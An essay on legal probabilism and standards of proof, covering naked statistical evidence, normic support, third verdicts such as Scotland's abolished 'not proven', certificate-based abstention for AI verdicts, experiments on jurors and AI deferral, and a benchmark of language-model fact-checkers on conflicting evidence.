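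Sarah Moss and several other philosophers think that a court should convict only if it knows the defendant is guilty. They draw on a puzzle about lotteries. Most of us would say we don't know before the draw that a ticket will lose, even at odds of ten million to one. Yet we say we know we have a meeting tomorrow, although meetings are cancelled far more often than such tickets win. The court in the prison yard case is like the ticket holder, because it has a high probability of guilt but doesn't know that the defendant is guilty.

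This rule gives the expected answer in both the rodeo and the yard cases, but nobody can know something false, so every wrongful conviction breaks it. A defender could reply that convicting an innocent person is always a mistake, though a careful jury isn't to blame for it. That may be right, but it gives the jury little guidance, because knowledge and well-supported error can look exactly the same to a jury.

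Martin Smith's theory of normic support avoids this problem. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim's falsehood would need a special explanation. If John turned out to have paid, that would need no special explanation, since 300 people did. If the eyewitness turned out to be wrong, we would want to know whether she lied, had a poor view or confused him with somebody else. Because such mistakes are possible, a verdict with normic support can still be false.

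One difficulty is that what needs explaining depends on what we know. A psychologist who has studied eyewitnesses may be no more surprised by their mistakes than by a paying customer at the rodeo. Ross also describes a case that combines several statistics. A bus injures a pedestrian on a route where the Blue company runs 75% of the buses and the Red company 25%. The bus leaves marks from a tyre used on 90% of Blue buses and 5% of Red ones, and police find a hubcap of a kind recorded on 96% of Blue buses and 2% of Red ones.

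The odds start at 3 to 1 for Blue. If tyres and hubcaps vary independently, the tyre multiplies the odds by 18 and the hubcap by 48, which gives 2,592 to 1, or 99.96%. Refusing to hold Blue liable then looks odd, even though all the evidence is statistical. Ross counts this against sensitivity, knowledge and normic support. It seems a much bigger problem for normic support, because a Red bus with both parts would be a mere coincidence, like a lottery win. It is less of a problem for sensitivity, because if a Red bus had caused the injury, the marks and the hubcap would probably have been different.

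### The case for probabilism

Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, offer a qualified defence of the view and answer objections to it. Probabilists can appeal to accuracy, since a court that convicts on evidence that is right 90% of the time but refuses evidence that is right 99% of the time will convict more innocent people per hundred convictions than if it accepted both. They can also accept the reluctance in the prison yard case but explain it differently. Perhaps the prisoner's guilt is proved, but the court has another reason not to punish him, such as the incentives that punishment would create.

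Another common complaint is that a threshold makes an arbitrary distinction between 94% and 95%. Ross points out that every standard has borderline cases, and a probability threshold only makes the line visible.

Conjunction is a harder problem for probabilists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists it among the challenges to their view. Suppose an accusation requires both that AI wrote the essay and that the student knew the rules forbade it. If each is 70% likely and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 49%. A panel would then find against the student if it checked each element separately, but clear her if it checked the accusation as a whole. Probabilists can insist on judging the accusation as a whole, but courts usually ask whether the claimant has proved each element.

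Refusing to accept statistics can also harm people. Ross discusses labourers who fell ill after several employers had exposed them to asbestos without proper protection. None could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, but the British courts let them rely on statistics about exposure and risk. Ross thinks this was right, partly because the workers would otherwise have received nothing. He concludes that whether to accept bare statistics depends on the case.

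The asbestos argument doesn't transfer well to accusations against students or suspects. All the employers had been negligent, so even one that hadn't caused the disease had done something wrong, whereas the prisoner who stood aside and the student who wrote her own essay did nothing wrong.

### One person, several probabilities

A probabilist also has to say which probability counts. Suppose the rodeo had an east stand with 400 people, of whom 240 paid, and a west stand with 600, of whom 60 paid, so that 300 of the 1,000 spectators still paid in total. If John sat in the east stand, the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 70% based on all spectators and 40% based on those in the east stand. Both figures are calibrated, but they fall on opposite sides of the civil threshold.

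This is the reference-class problem. The narrower group seems better, but adding John's age, job and arrival time would eventually leave only John, and nobody knows whether he paid. The groups would become too small to give reliable frequencies even before that. A detector has the same problem if its 80% scores are right 80% of the time across all students but only 50% of the time for students writing in a second language.

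One of Niall's two examples of the damage a badly chosen comparison group can do comes from England. After Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients, a pilot system monitored death rates among other doctors' patients. It found that one doctor had a higher rate than Shipman. This doctor worked in a seaside town full of retirement homes and helped his patients to die outside hospital, as many of them wanted. He might not have stood out if he had been compared with doctors in similar towns.

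The other example is an Australian lawsuit over the painkiller Vioxx. The trial judge found that the drug had materially increased the claimant's risk of a heart attack, but the appeal court ruled that this didn't show the drug had caused his heart attack. The court said population evidence was of no use unless he was "the usual case", and he had other risk factors that could explain the attack.

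The same problem arises with non-statistical evidence. A court assessing an eyewitness's reliability can compare her with all eyewitnesses, with those who saw a stranger at night, or with those who were also frightened. Leaving the probability unstated makes the choice of group harder to see and challenge. An AI system that reports a probability could at least identify the group it comes from and indicate whether using other reasonable groups would change it.

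### Whether a match score is bare statistics

DNA evidence is numerical, much like the rodeo count. Ross describes an expert who gives a one-in-ten-million chance of a random match. Courts have struggled over whether a match is enough to convict in a "cold hit" case, where police find the suspect by searching a database and have no other evidence.

Courts usually treat DNA as evidence about the individual, and its sensitivity is a reason to do so. A match depends on the suspect's own body and on a trace from the crime scene. If somebody else had left the trace, the suspect's profile would almost certainly not have matched. Normic support seems to count against this treatment, since a random match is just an unlikely coincidence. Ross suggests that such a low chance of a random match may produce full belief in guilt, which a 70% chance of guilt does not.

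A face-recognition score is also evidence about an individual, because it compares this person's face with this image. So is an AI-text score, which depends on what the student handed in. Neither is bare statistical evidence like the class survey, but evidence about an individual can still be weak. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000, and police search 10 million photographs. They should expect about 100 innocent matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and matches too, each match has only about a 1% chance of being the culprit, before any other evidence. If the same search used a DNA test that wrongly matched one innocent person in ten million, each match would have about a 50% chance of being the culprit.

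A score can also be sensitive for one student and not for another. If a student normally writes nothing like an AI model, an honest essay would probably have scored low, so a high score is some evidence that she used AI. If another student's own style closely resembles AI output, her score would have been high whether or not she used it. Her score is specific to her essay, but it is little better as evidence of what she did than the count at the rodeo is of whether John paid. The instructor sees the same number for both students and needs earlier work or drafts to tell the two cases apart.

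### Verdicts between guilty and not guilty

Courts have traditionally had to answer yes or no. Lord Hoffmann, an English judge, described a legal system in which "the only values are 0 and 1". Once a civil court finds that a past event was more likely than not, it treats the event as certain. But courts do use probabilities for what would have happened or might still happen. If an injury took away someone's 30% chance of higher earnings, an Australian court can account for that chance in the damages.

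AI makes it more important to know what a probability describes. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett compare two predictions in a negligence case. In one, image software gives an 80% chance that a blurred licence plate belongs to the defendant's driver. In the other, the driver's identity is undisputed, and a model trained on past rulings gives an 80% chance that a court would call him an employee, which would make the defendant liable. They argue that a 50% threshold may suit the first prediction, where there is a fact to get right.

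A 50% threshold doesn't suit a probability that reflects disagreement among judges. If judges would rule for the injured person in 80 of 100 similar cases, the threshold would make the injured person win all 100. It would also change settlements. A million-dollar claim with an 80% chance of success might settle for about $800,000 under human judges, but for nearly the full million under the threshold, and a claim with a 20% chance would become worthless. A moderation system that learned from past decisions has the same weakness if its "80% likely to be a violation" partly measures disagreement among moderators about the rule.

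Ross questions whether verdicts need to be binary. "Not guilty" covers everyone from a victim of mistaken identity to someone the jury thought was probably guilty. A middle verdict would tell the public more and would let people who are fully acquitted clear their names. Ross rejects the complaint that such a verdict is a failure to decide, arguing that uncertainty can be the correct final response to the evidence, as it is before a coin toss.

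Israel has a separate acquittal "on the basis of doubt", which can reduce a person's right to compensation for imprisonment. For several centuries, Scotland had a "not proven" verdict, which freed the accused just as "not guilty" did. Studies suggest that a third verdict leads some jurors not to convict, which protects innocent people but frees some guilty ones. The campaign group Rape Crisis Scotland points out that "not proven" made up 44% of acquittals in rape cases, compared with 20% for other crimes.

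Scotland has now abolished the not proven verdict. The Scottish Parliament passed the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* in September 2025, and since 1 January 2026 new criminal trials have had only two possible verdicts, guilty and not guilty. The reasons given in the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) are that the verdict had no statutory definition, that people widely misunderstood it, and that it could leave complainers without closure and the accused with a lingering stigma. The same reform raised the majority needed for a conviction from 8 of 15 jurors to 10. According to *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the Law Society of Scotland, the solicitors' professional body, still had significant worries about the change just before it took effect.

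An AI system that returns "undetermined" could cause the same confusion if nobody defines the word. It could also stigmatize a student, because a teacher may take it to mean "probably guilty". But unlike a court, an AI system doesn't have to end the case. If it abstains, the institution's own burden of proof still applies, and a student who hasn't been proved guilty should go unpunished.

### A certificate for each verdict

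Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that in high-stakes settings an AI system be allowed to return Asserted or Denied only with a certificate, a package of evidence and calculations that others can inspect and contest. Without one, it must return a third status, Undetermined. Each status describes what the system is entitled to say on the public evidence at that time, so the status may change even if the truth doesn't.

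The idea comes from L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that a mathematical statement is true only once somebody has constructed a proof. Until then, he would accept neither the statement nor its denial. Jülich adopts this practice of withholding judgment but does not claim that ordinary facts are neither true nor false until someone proves them.

A certificate has to pass an internal and a public test. Internally, the system must give guaranteed lower and upper bounds, $\ell$ and $u$, for its score. With a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

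- Asserted if $\ell \geq \tau$,
- Denied if $u < \tau$,
- Undetermined otherwise.

The certificate must publicly identify its sources, show where they came from, state which cases the method covers, and give people a way to challenge it. Both the system's owner and an auditor must be able to check it. The institution sets the threshold and the standard of evidence.

Jülich gives the example of a fictional minister. A newspaper reports that he quietly leased oil reserves to a few companies on very generous terms, and rumours then spread that company executives gave him loans and gifts. The threshold for calling him corrupt is 0.7. An ordinary system might produce a score of 0.73 and label him probably corrupt. Jülich's system finds that the early reports support any score from 0.42 to 0.81, so it returns Undetermined, with a note that no official findings exist yet. A congressional committee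 then publishes contracts, letters and sworn testimony. The range narrows to 0.76 to 0.84, and the system returns Asserted. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the range had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.29, the system would have returned Denied.

An "undetermined" result must come with a reason. The public evidence may be too thin, the case may fall outside the system's scope, the bounds may be too wide, or the system may have run out of computing time. Giving the reason makes the result more useful than "not proven" was, because the accused can see what would have to change.

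If the range were 0.60 to 0.65, the rule would return Denied because the score is certainly below 0.7, even though the evidence would still favour corruption. A reader would take "denied" to mean that the minister was probably innocent. This confuses "not proved" with "disproved", the same ambiguity that Ross finds in "not guilty". Separate thresholds for asserting and denying, as in Chow's rule, would fix it.

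The arithmetic doesn't settle the proof paradox either. In the prison yard, the system could certify that each prisoner's probability of guilt is exactly 0.99, which clears a threshold of 0.95. It may then assert guilt only if the public standard allows a verdict based on statistics alone, a question Jülich leaves to the institution. The certificate would at least show that the case against each prisoner rested entirely on a headcount.

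### What the lemma proves

Jülich also proves a short lemma about binary interfaces, which return Asserted or Denied for every case in their scope. If every answer comes with a certificate that a reliable checker accepts, then running the system and checking its certificates is a procedure for deciding the question in every case. So if no such procedure exists, the system must sometimes answer without a valid certificate. It can avoid this only by returning Undetermined in some cases or by narrowing its scope.

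Jülich calls the result elementary, and it is easy to read too much into it. It concerns whether the score passes the threshold, not whether the minister took bribes. A computer can always tell whether a stored 0.73 is at least 0.7. An answer of "undetermined" becomes necessary only when the certificate has to cover something harder, such as how the score would change if the input changed slightly or the system weighted the sources differently. The result depends mainly on the demand for that kind of certificate, and an institution needs its own reasons for making that demand.

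Jülich insists that Undetermined is mandatory under fixed rules, unlike an abstention rate that a developer can tune. But Jülich acknowledges that a vendor can change how often Undetermined appears by narrowing the scope, cutting the computing budget or moving the threshold. The remedy is to fix these settings in advance and let outsiders audit them.

### Whether the rule would silence accurate systems

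A rule like this could stop a system from giving verdicts that are nearly always right. Guaranteed bounds tend to widen as calculations pass through a large neural network, so a system may be very accurate and still unable to certify most of its answers. Jülich accepts that the system would often have to abstain where an ordinary model would give a high-confidence answer, and that frustrated users may turn to systems without such limits. Groups poorly represented in the training data may also get more than their share of Undetermined results and face the resulting delays.

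Jülich replies that the rule is only for high-stakes uses, where unwarranted confidence is often worse than restraint. Whether that is true depends on who decides the cases the system declines. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time but can certify only 40 of every 100 cases, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time handles the other 60. The reviewer would make about six mistakes. If the system were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, it would make about one, so restraint would harm the people in about five more cases.

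The loss is smaller if the system still reports its score and evidence, which Jülich allows. The reviewer can then consider the score along with anything the system didn't have, such as the student's drafts. But if the reviewer bases the verdict on the score alone, the certificate rule changes little except who signs the verdict.

An accurate system might also obtain certificates more easily. Jülich accepts a calibration guarantee as part of a certificate if it states which group of cases it covers. A system with a strong record could then issue many more verdicts, but the guarantee would hold only on average across that group. The accused would be entitled to ask why that group was the right one for her, and a useful certificate would have to give her enough information to argue that it wasn't.

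## Studies of people: how judges, jurors and reviewers handle probabilities

The rodeo and prison yard cases depend partly on what most people would be willing to do, which psychologists can test. They have also tested how people decide when an AI system refers a case to them.

### Putting a number on the standards of proof

Many judges will put percentages on the standards of proof when asked to in a questionnaire. In 1982, the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published answers from 195 US federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers from 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a form at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

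| Standard | Average, 1982 | Average, later survey | Standard deviation, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 |
| Balance of probabilities | 55% | 54% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, the standard deviation means that about two-thirds of the judges put probable cause between 33% and 66%. McCauliff's judges put it anywhere from 10% to 90%. The two standards with the widest spread govern police stops, searches and arrests, so one judge could decide that a match with a 45% probability justifies an arrest while another decides it doesn't. The later survey covered only judges who attended the conferences, so its averages may not hold for judges in general.

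There is more agreement about criminal convictions. An average threshold of 90% implies that a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, which is close to Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. Twenty-one of McCauliff's judges answered 100%, which would acquit almost everyone. In some studies, members of the public set a lower threshold. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports an average of 8.9 out of 10 from judges and 7.9 from 69 jurors. In a 1996 study by Horowitz and Kirkpatrick, summarised in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, 480 adults eligible for jury service averaged 61%, which implies that a false conviction is only about one and a half times as bad as a false acquittal.

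One court has used such a survey to decide a case. In 2004, an appeal court in Washington, D.C. overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only evidence was a witness who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan's survey to show that judges want more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Nobody had checked how often witnesses who say "seven or eight" are right, so the witness's rating was a score and could not be treated as a probability.

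Stating the standard of proof as a number can still be useful. In mock trials that Kagehiro and Stanton ran in 1985, changing the standard's legal wording did not affect verdicts, but raising a stated percentage from 51% to 71% or 91% led to more acquittals. A university that wants its panels to be stricter may need to give them a percentage.

### The bus cases

In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells showed that people often don't find against a defendant even when they think the probability is above the threshold, contrary to what legal probabilists would expect.

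Wells's participants acted as jurors in a civil case. A bus has killed Mrs Prob's dog, and she is colour-blind, so she can't say whether it belonged to the Blue Bus Company or the Grey Bus Company. No other company uses the road. Niedermeier (1999), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*, describes two versions of the evidence:

- An official compares tyre tracks from the scene with ten buses from each company. They match eight of the blue buses and two of the grey ones.
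- An official compares the tracks using a method that is right 80% of the time, and testifies that he believes a blue bus killed the dog.

Participants in both groups were told to apply the balance of probabilities, and they put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at close to 80%. Fewer than 20% found the Blue Bus Company liable in the first version, compared with nearly 70% in the second. When the only evidence was that the company ran 80% of the traffic, about 8% found it liable.

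Wells thought that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If a grey bus killed the dog, the official who blamed a blue one was wrong, but the tracks still match eight blue buses and two grey ones. Some philosophers ask for a similar property, which they call sensitivity.

Later experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé thought that verdicts depend on how easily jurors can imagine that Blue was not responsible. Two grey buses with matching tyres make that simple to picture. The researchers compared this case with one in which a single bus from each company partly matched and the test gave an 80% chance that the blue bus had left the tracks. Participants again put the probability that Blue was responsible at about 80%, but 47% found Blue liable, against 25% when the two grey buses matched completely. Fewer participants also found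 Blue liable when a defence lawyer suggested that a second bus might have driven over the tracks.

Support for this idea is mixed, though. In a follow-up with 72 students, Niedermeier added a technical note on how such mistakes happen. Liability verdicts fell from 39% to 24%, a drop that could easily be chance in a group that small. The probabilities the students gave also fell.

In *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (2012), Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes replicated Wells's result and concluded that probability is only one of several things that determine a verdict. In one of their five experiments, adding a witness whose testimony carried no information changed participants' verdicts but not their probability estimates. This is worrying for anyone who relies on corroboration, because a second AI-text detector no better than a coin toss might still persuade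 a panel to find against a student.

The witness doesn't seem to have to be human. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé tested a version in which a computer program named the responsible company, and Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reports that participants accepted its conclusion as readily as a person's. So a tool that prints "AI-written (80% accurate)" would probably lead to more findings of misconduct than one that prints "80% of essays like this are AI-written", even if readers took the same probability from both. These experiments can't settle whether jurors are wrong to hesitate over the bare percentage.

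### Leaving the conclusion to the court

Many forensic scientists avoid giving verdicts. They report a likelihood ratio, such as "these fibres are 1,000 times more probable if they came from the suspect's coat than if they came from another coat", and the court decides whose coat it was. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this practice in a 2015 guideline. The expert knows about the fibres but not the alibi or the motive, which also affect the probability that the fibres came from the suspect's coat.

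Leaving the categorical judgment to a court works only if the court can interpret the probabilities it receives. Hans, in *Juries Judging Science*, lists statistics and probability estimates among the evidence that jurors find hardest. A common mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, as in *People v Collins*, which treats the rarity of a match as the probability that the person who matched is innocent. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, found that students made this mistake more often when the statistic was worded as the chance that an innocent person would match than when it was worded as the percentage of people who match.

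Describing the strength of evidence in words instead of numbers brings other problems. The forensic psychologist Kristy Martire gave mock jurors incriminating forensic reports and found that small changes in wording greatly changed their reactions, according to the National Association of Science Writers in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. Martire and colleagues had earlier found that people who read that the evidence gave "weak" support to the prosecution sometimes became less inclined to believe in guilt, even though such evidence still favors guilt.

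In *Verbal and Numeric Eyewitness Confidence*, Pennekamp (2025) had 468 mock jurors read about an eyewitness who was "certain", "uncertain", 88% confident or 28% confident. They convicted more often when the confidence was expressed in words than in numbers. Pennekamp suggests that jurors can interpret vague words to fit the identification. They may also have taken "certain" to mean more than 88%, and so responded to a stronger claim.

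### When "inconclusive" counts as an error

Examiners who compare fingerprints or fired cartridges often report one of three conclusions: identification, elimination or inconclusive. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues at Ames Laboratory in Iowa measured how often firearms examiners are wrong by sending test sets to 218 of them, and published the results in 2014. Each examiner judged whether cartridge cases came from the same pistol, and the researchers knew the correct answers.

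| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pistol | 1,075 | 11 | 4 |
| Different pistols | 22 | 735 | 1,421 |

The false positive rate depends heavily on what one does with the 735 inconclusive answers:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not wrong | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
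| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

The Ames researchers used the first method, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which reviewed forensic methods for the White House in 2016, used the second. Defenders of these methods argue that "inconclusive" can't be false because it makes no claim about the pistol, and that some marks are too poor to judge. Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" when the marks are good enough to decide has made a mistake. They also worry that examiners who know they are being tested can protect their record by abstaining on the hard comparisons.

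Calling all 735 answers errors is misleading, because none of them linked an innocent person's gun to a crime. But the critics are right that 1% is a poor guide to casework if examiners would have given a definite answer in a real case. An independent panel could help by rating in advance which marks are good enough to support a definite answer.

Likelihood ratios avoid much of the dispute because nobody has to score an answer as right or wrong. In this study, an identification was about 98 times more probable if the pistol was the same, and "inconclusive" was about 33 times more probable if the pistols were different. A court that treated these examiners' "inconclusive" answers as neutral would therefore have ignored fairly strong evidence in the suspect's favour. The ratio could be quite different elsewhere, since some laboratories restrict when an examiner may eliminate a gun. An AI system's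 abstentions could favour one side in the same way, and its testers can check by counting them separately for guilty and innocent cases.

### What reviewers do when a tool abstains

Most research on learning to defer uses decisions people made without AI and assumes they would decide the same way after a system passed them a case. Two experiments have tested this assumption.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know it had deferred on every one. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

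Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. The researchers think the note may have warned people that a photograph was difficult, so they looked harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could improve their accuracy less.

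The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help once the model was right on more than about 63% of the photographs it deferred. Across all the test photographs it deferred, it was right on 57.7%. These results therefore support withholding a prediction that is little better than chance, but not one that is still fairly informative. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would carry over to other data or to people with more expertise.

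Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, got a less encouraging result. They recruited 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing problems, using vignettes based on 45 real hospital cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more, they saw either a score from 0 to 100 for every condition, or a display in which the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, had given way to the message "the model defers to you". On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, they did as follows:

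| | No AI | AI score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, the clinicians no longer made the extra false positives, but they still made the extra false negatives. They may have taken an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. They could also see the scores for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention to those instead. Accuracy was 7 points lower with deferral than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

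The two experiments may differ because of what else was on the screen. Bondi's participants answered one question per photograph, while the clinicians saw a partly filled list. A moderation tool that scores a message for fraud and harassment but defers on threats is more like the clinicians' display, and a moderator might take the deferral to mean that there was no threat. The baselines also differ, because Bondi's photographs with no message were mixed in with photographs that had one, so the experiment lacks a true comparison with people working without AI.

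An institution that measures its reviewers' accuracy without the tool may therefore misjudge how often they will err when the tool defers to them. If moderators behaved like these clinicians, a platform would expect them to miss 31% of violations, but they would miss 42%. The additional misses would not harm an innocent user. A teacher might react in the opposite way and treat "undetermined" as a reason for suspicion, but neither experiment tested accusations.

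Experience with such tools might help. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used them before and by 13 among those who hadn't. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't design the study to compare the two groups.

Another option is to show every answer that remains plausible, as conformal prediction does. Saka cites one group that found people are more accurate with such sets than with sets of a fixed size, and another that warns the sets don't automatically improve decisions. So far, there is stronger evidence that the display matters than that any particular display is best.

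### Reviewers under time pressure

These experiments left out conditions that police officers and moderators work under. The clinicians made decisions about nine hypothetical patients in about 20 minutes for a $50 gift card, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Jabbour and colleagues expect that real pressure could change how much clinicians rely on AI, but they can't say in which direction.

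Time pressure could weaken whatever makes jurors hesitate over a bare percentage. Tripp tested the theory that people pick up a probability quickly but need slower reasoning to reach a verdict, by having 152 students judge the bus case while remembering a sequence of either two or seven colours. The results gave the theory some support. However, the students were split into sixteen groups averaging fewer than ten each, and remembering colours is a poor substitute for the pressure of reviewing a queue of 500 reported posts.

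The mix of cases was also unusual. The wildlife model was wrong on half of its photographs, and half of the AI-assisted patients had at least one condition on which the AI deferred or was likely to mislead. A moderator whose tool is right 99 times in 100 may stop checking it, and may handle a rare deferral either with special care or as quickly as any other case. A half-hour experiment can't show which habit develops over a year.

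Police officers may also never find out whether a match was right, so they can't learn from their mistakes as a clinician with years of feedback might. Some have treated a face-recognition match as proof, and no laboratory study can measure how often a message declining to name a suspect would have stopped them. A platform could better estimate how deferrals affect its moderators' decisions by randomly showing them either a score or a deferral on real posts, then having a second team review the same posts without the tool or the time limit.

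## Benchmarks: whether language models withhold verdicts they cannot support

Experiments on reviewers begin after a system has deferred, but a language model may never defer, even when its instructions allow it to. Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how often models defer.

### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

The closest test of whether models issue unsupported verdicts comes from Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*. Each model acted as a fact-checker, reading a claim and some evidence and returning one of four labels:

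- **Supports:** the evidence consistently supports the claim.
- **Refutes:** the evidence consistently refutes it.
- **Conflicting:** the evidence points both ways, or the claim is partly true or misleading.
- **Not enough evidence:** the evidence doesn't settle the claim in either direction.

Most of the results come from 285 claims in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. Of these, 150 are labeled as having conflicting evidence, 35 as having too little, and 100 as having evidence that clearly supports or refutes them. A second set, VitaminC-Mixed, has 250 claims. Its conflicts were created by joining a sentence that supports a claim to one that refutes it. The models received all the evidence directly, so they couldn't have overlooked one side by searching badly.

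A panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) decided by majority vote. It picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models, working alone, did so more often:

| Model | Picked a side, conflicting evidence | Picked a side, too little evidence | Correct on clear-cut claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
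| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

The figures above are for AVeriTeC. On VitaminC-Mixed, the four models picked a side on 24% to 38% of the conflicting claims, and gpt-oss-120b, the worst of the four on AVeriTeC, did best. Mistral's low rate on AVeriTeC is less impressive because the model also called 18% of the clear-cut claims conflicting. Xu ran all four models with reasoning off or at a minimum, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

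The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The rates in the table come from a prompt that listed four situations calling for "conflicting", told the model not to label such cases "refutes", and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four labels and briefly defined them, all four models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The models also mislabelled fewer clear-cut claims under the detailed prompt, so it wasn't just pushing them to answer "conflicting" every time. A school that adds an "undetermined" option to its tool without explaining when to use it should expect the tool to choose it too rarely.

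Majority voting hid some of the models' doubt. In 13 of 27 panel errors, one model declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a verdict reduced the panel's rate from 18.7% to 10%, but also reduced its accuracy on clear-cut claims from 78% to 67%.

### Models that could see the conflict

A model might pick a side because it misread the evidence. To check, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence again in a new conversation, without its earlier answer or the four labels. Xu asked only whether the evidence contained substantial support and substantial refutation, and required the model to quote a passage for each.

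GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models often missed conflicts they had reported earlier, so they failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, and their results are inconclusive.

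The new question directed attention to the conflict, so this doesn't prove that either model had detected it when choosing its label. It does suggest that improving how well models read evidence wouldn't be enough. Making the models list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding helped three of the four. But GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer errors on conflicting claims while calling 11 more clear-cut claims conflicting.

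### Why a confidence threshold misses the problem

Selective classification would let the panel pick a side only when its confidence is high. The panel's confidence was well calibrated on the clear-cut claims, but it averaged 0.93 when the panel correctly picked a side and 0.90 when it picked one despite conflicting evidence. That leaves little room for a threshold between them. A threshold of 0.90 stopped 12 of the 28 errors but also blocked 13 of the 78 correct verdicts.

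The confidence number reflects how strongly a model prefers one side to the other. That preference can be strong when most of the evidence points one way, even if some important evidence points the other way. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

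A probabilist could fairly object that a 96% probability that a claim is false already accounts for the contrary evidence. That seems right for a claim that must be either true or false, such as one about who was driving a car. It is less convincing when the claim is true in one sense and false in another. If a student wrote an essay and Grammarly then rewrote some of its sentences, "AI wrote this essay" is partly true, and a more accurate probability wouldn't show which part.

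Some tools instead use the probability that a model assigned to the word it printed, but this score does no better. In a separate run of gpt-oss-120b, the probability of the verdict word never fell below 99.99%, because the model had to write out its reasoning first, and that reasoning had effectively determined the verdict. A user who took that figure for the probability that the verdict was correct would be badly misled.

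### Conflicting and insufficient evidence

"Conflicting" and "not enough evidence" are both abstentions, but they call for different next steps. If an instructor has only a detector score from a short paragraph, the evidence is insufficient, and the instructor should look for drafts or a revision history. If the score is 98% and the revision history shows six hours of steady typing, the evidence conflicts. Xu argues that searching for more evidence can fix insufficiency but not conflict, because in a conflict nothing was missing. In practice, new evidence can sometimes settle a conflict too, for instance by showing that the student was copying from another screen. But someone still has to weigh the score against the revision history, and a tool that reports only "uncertain" doesn't show that the two conflict.

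The panel of models could distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" on 24 of the 35 claims that lacked evidence and "conflicting" on 116 of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence. It picked a side on 17% of the first group and 18.7% of the second, so this error isn't specific to conflicting evidence. The models seem to underuse both ways of declining to give a verdict.

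### How far the labels can be trusted

All these rates count an answer as wrong if it differs from the data set's label, and the "conflicting" labels may not be reliable. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well overall, but nobody has published how well they agreed on that label. Xu began a human check but didn't complete it. In a trial round, two reviewers read the same 20 claims. One thought three should stay unresolved, and the other thought two different ones should. A separate reading found that 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to be definitely true or false, often because they gave no date or used words like "unfair".

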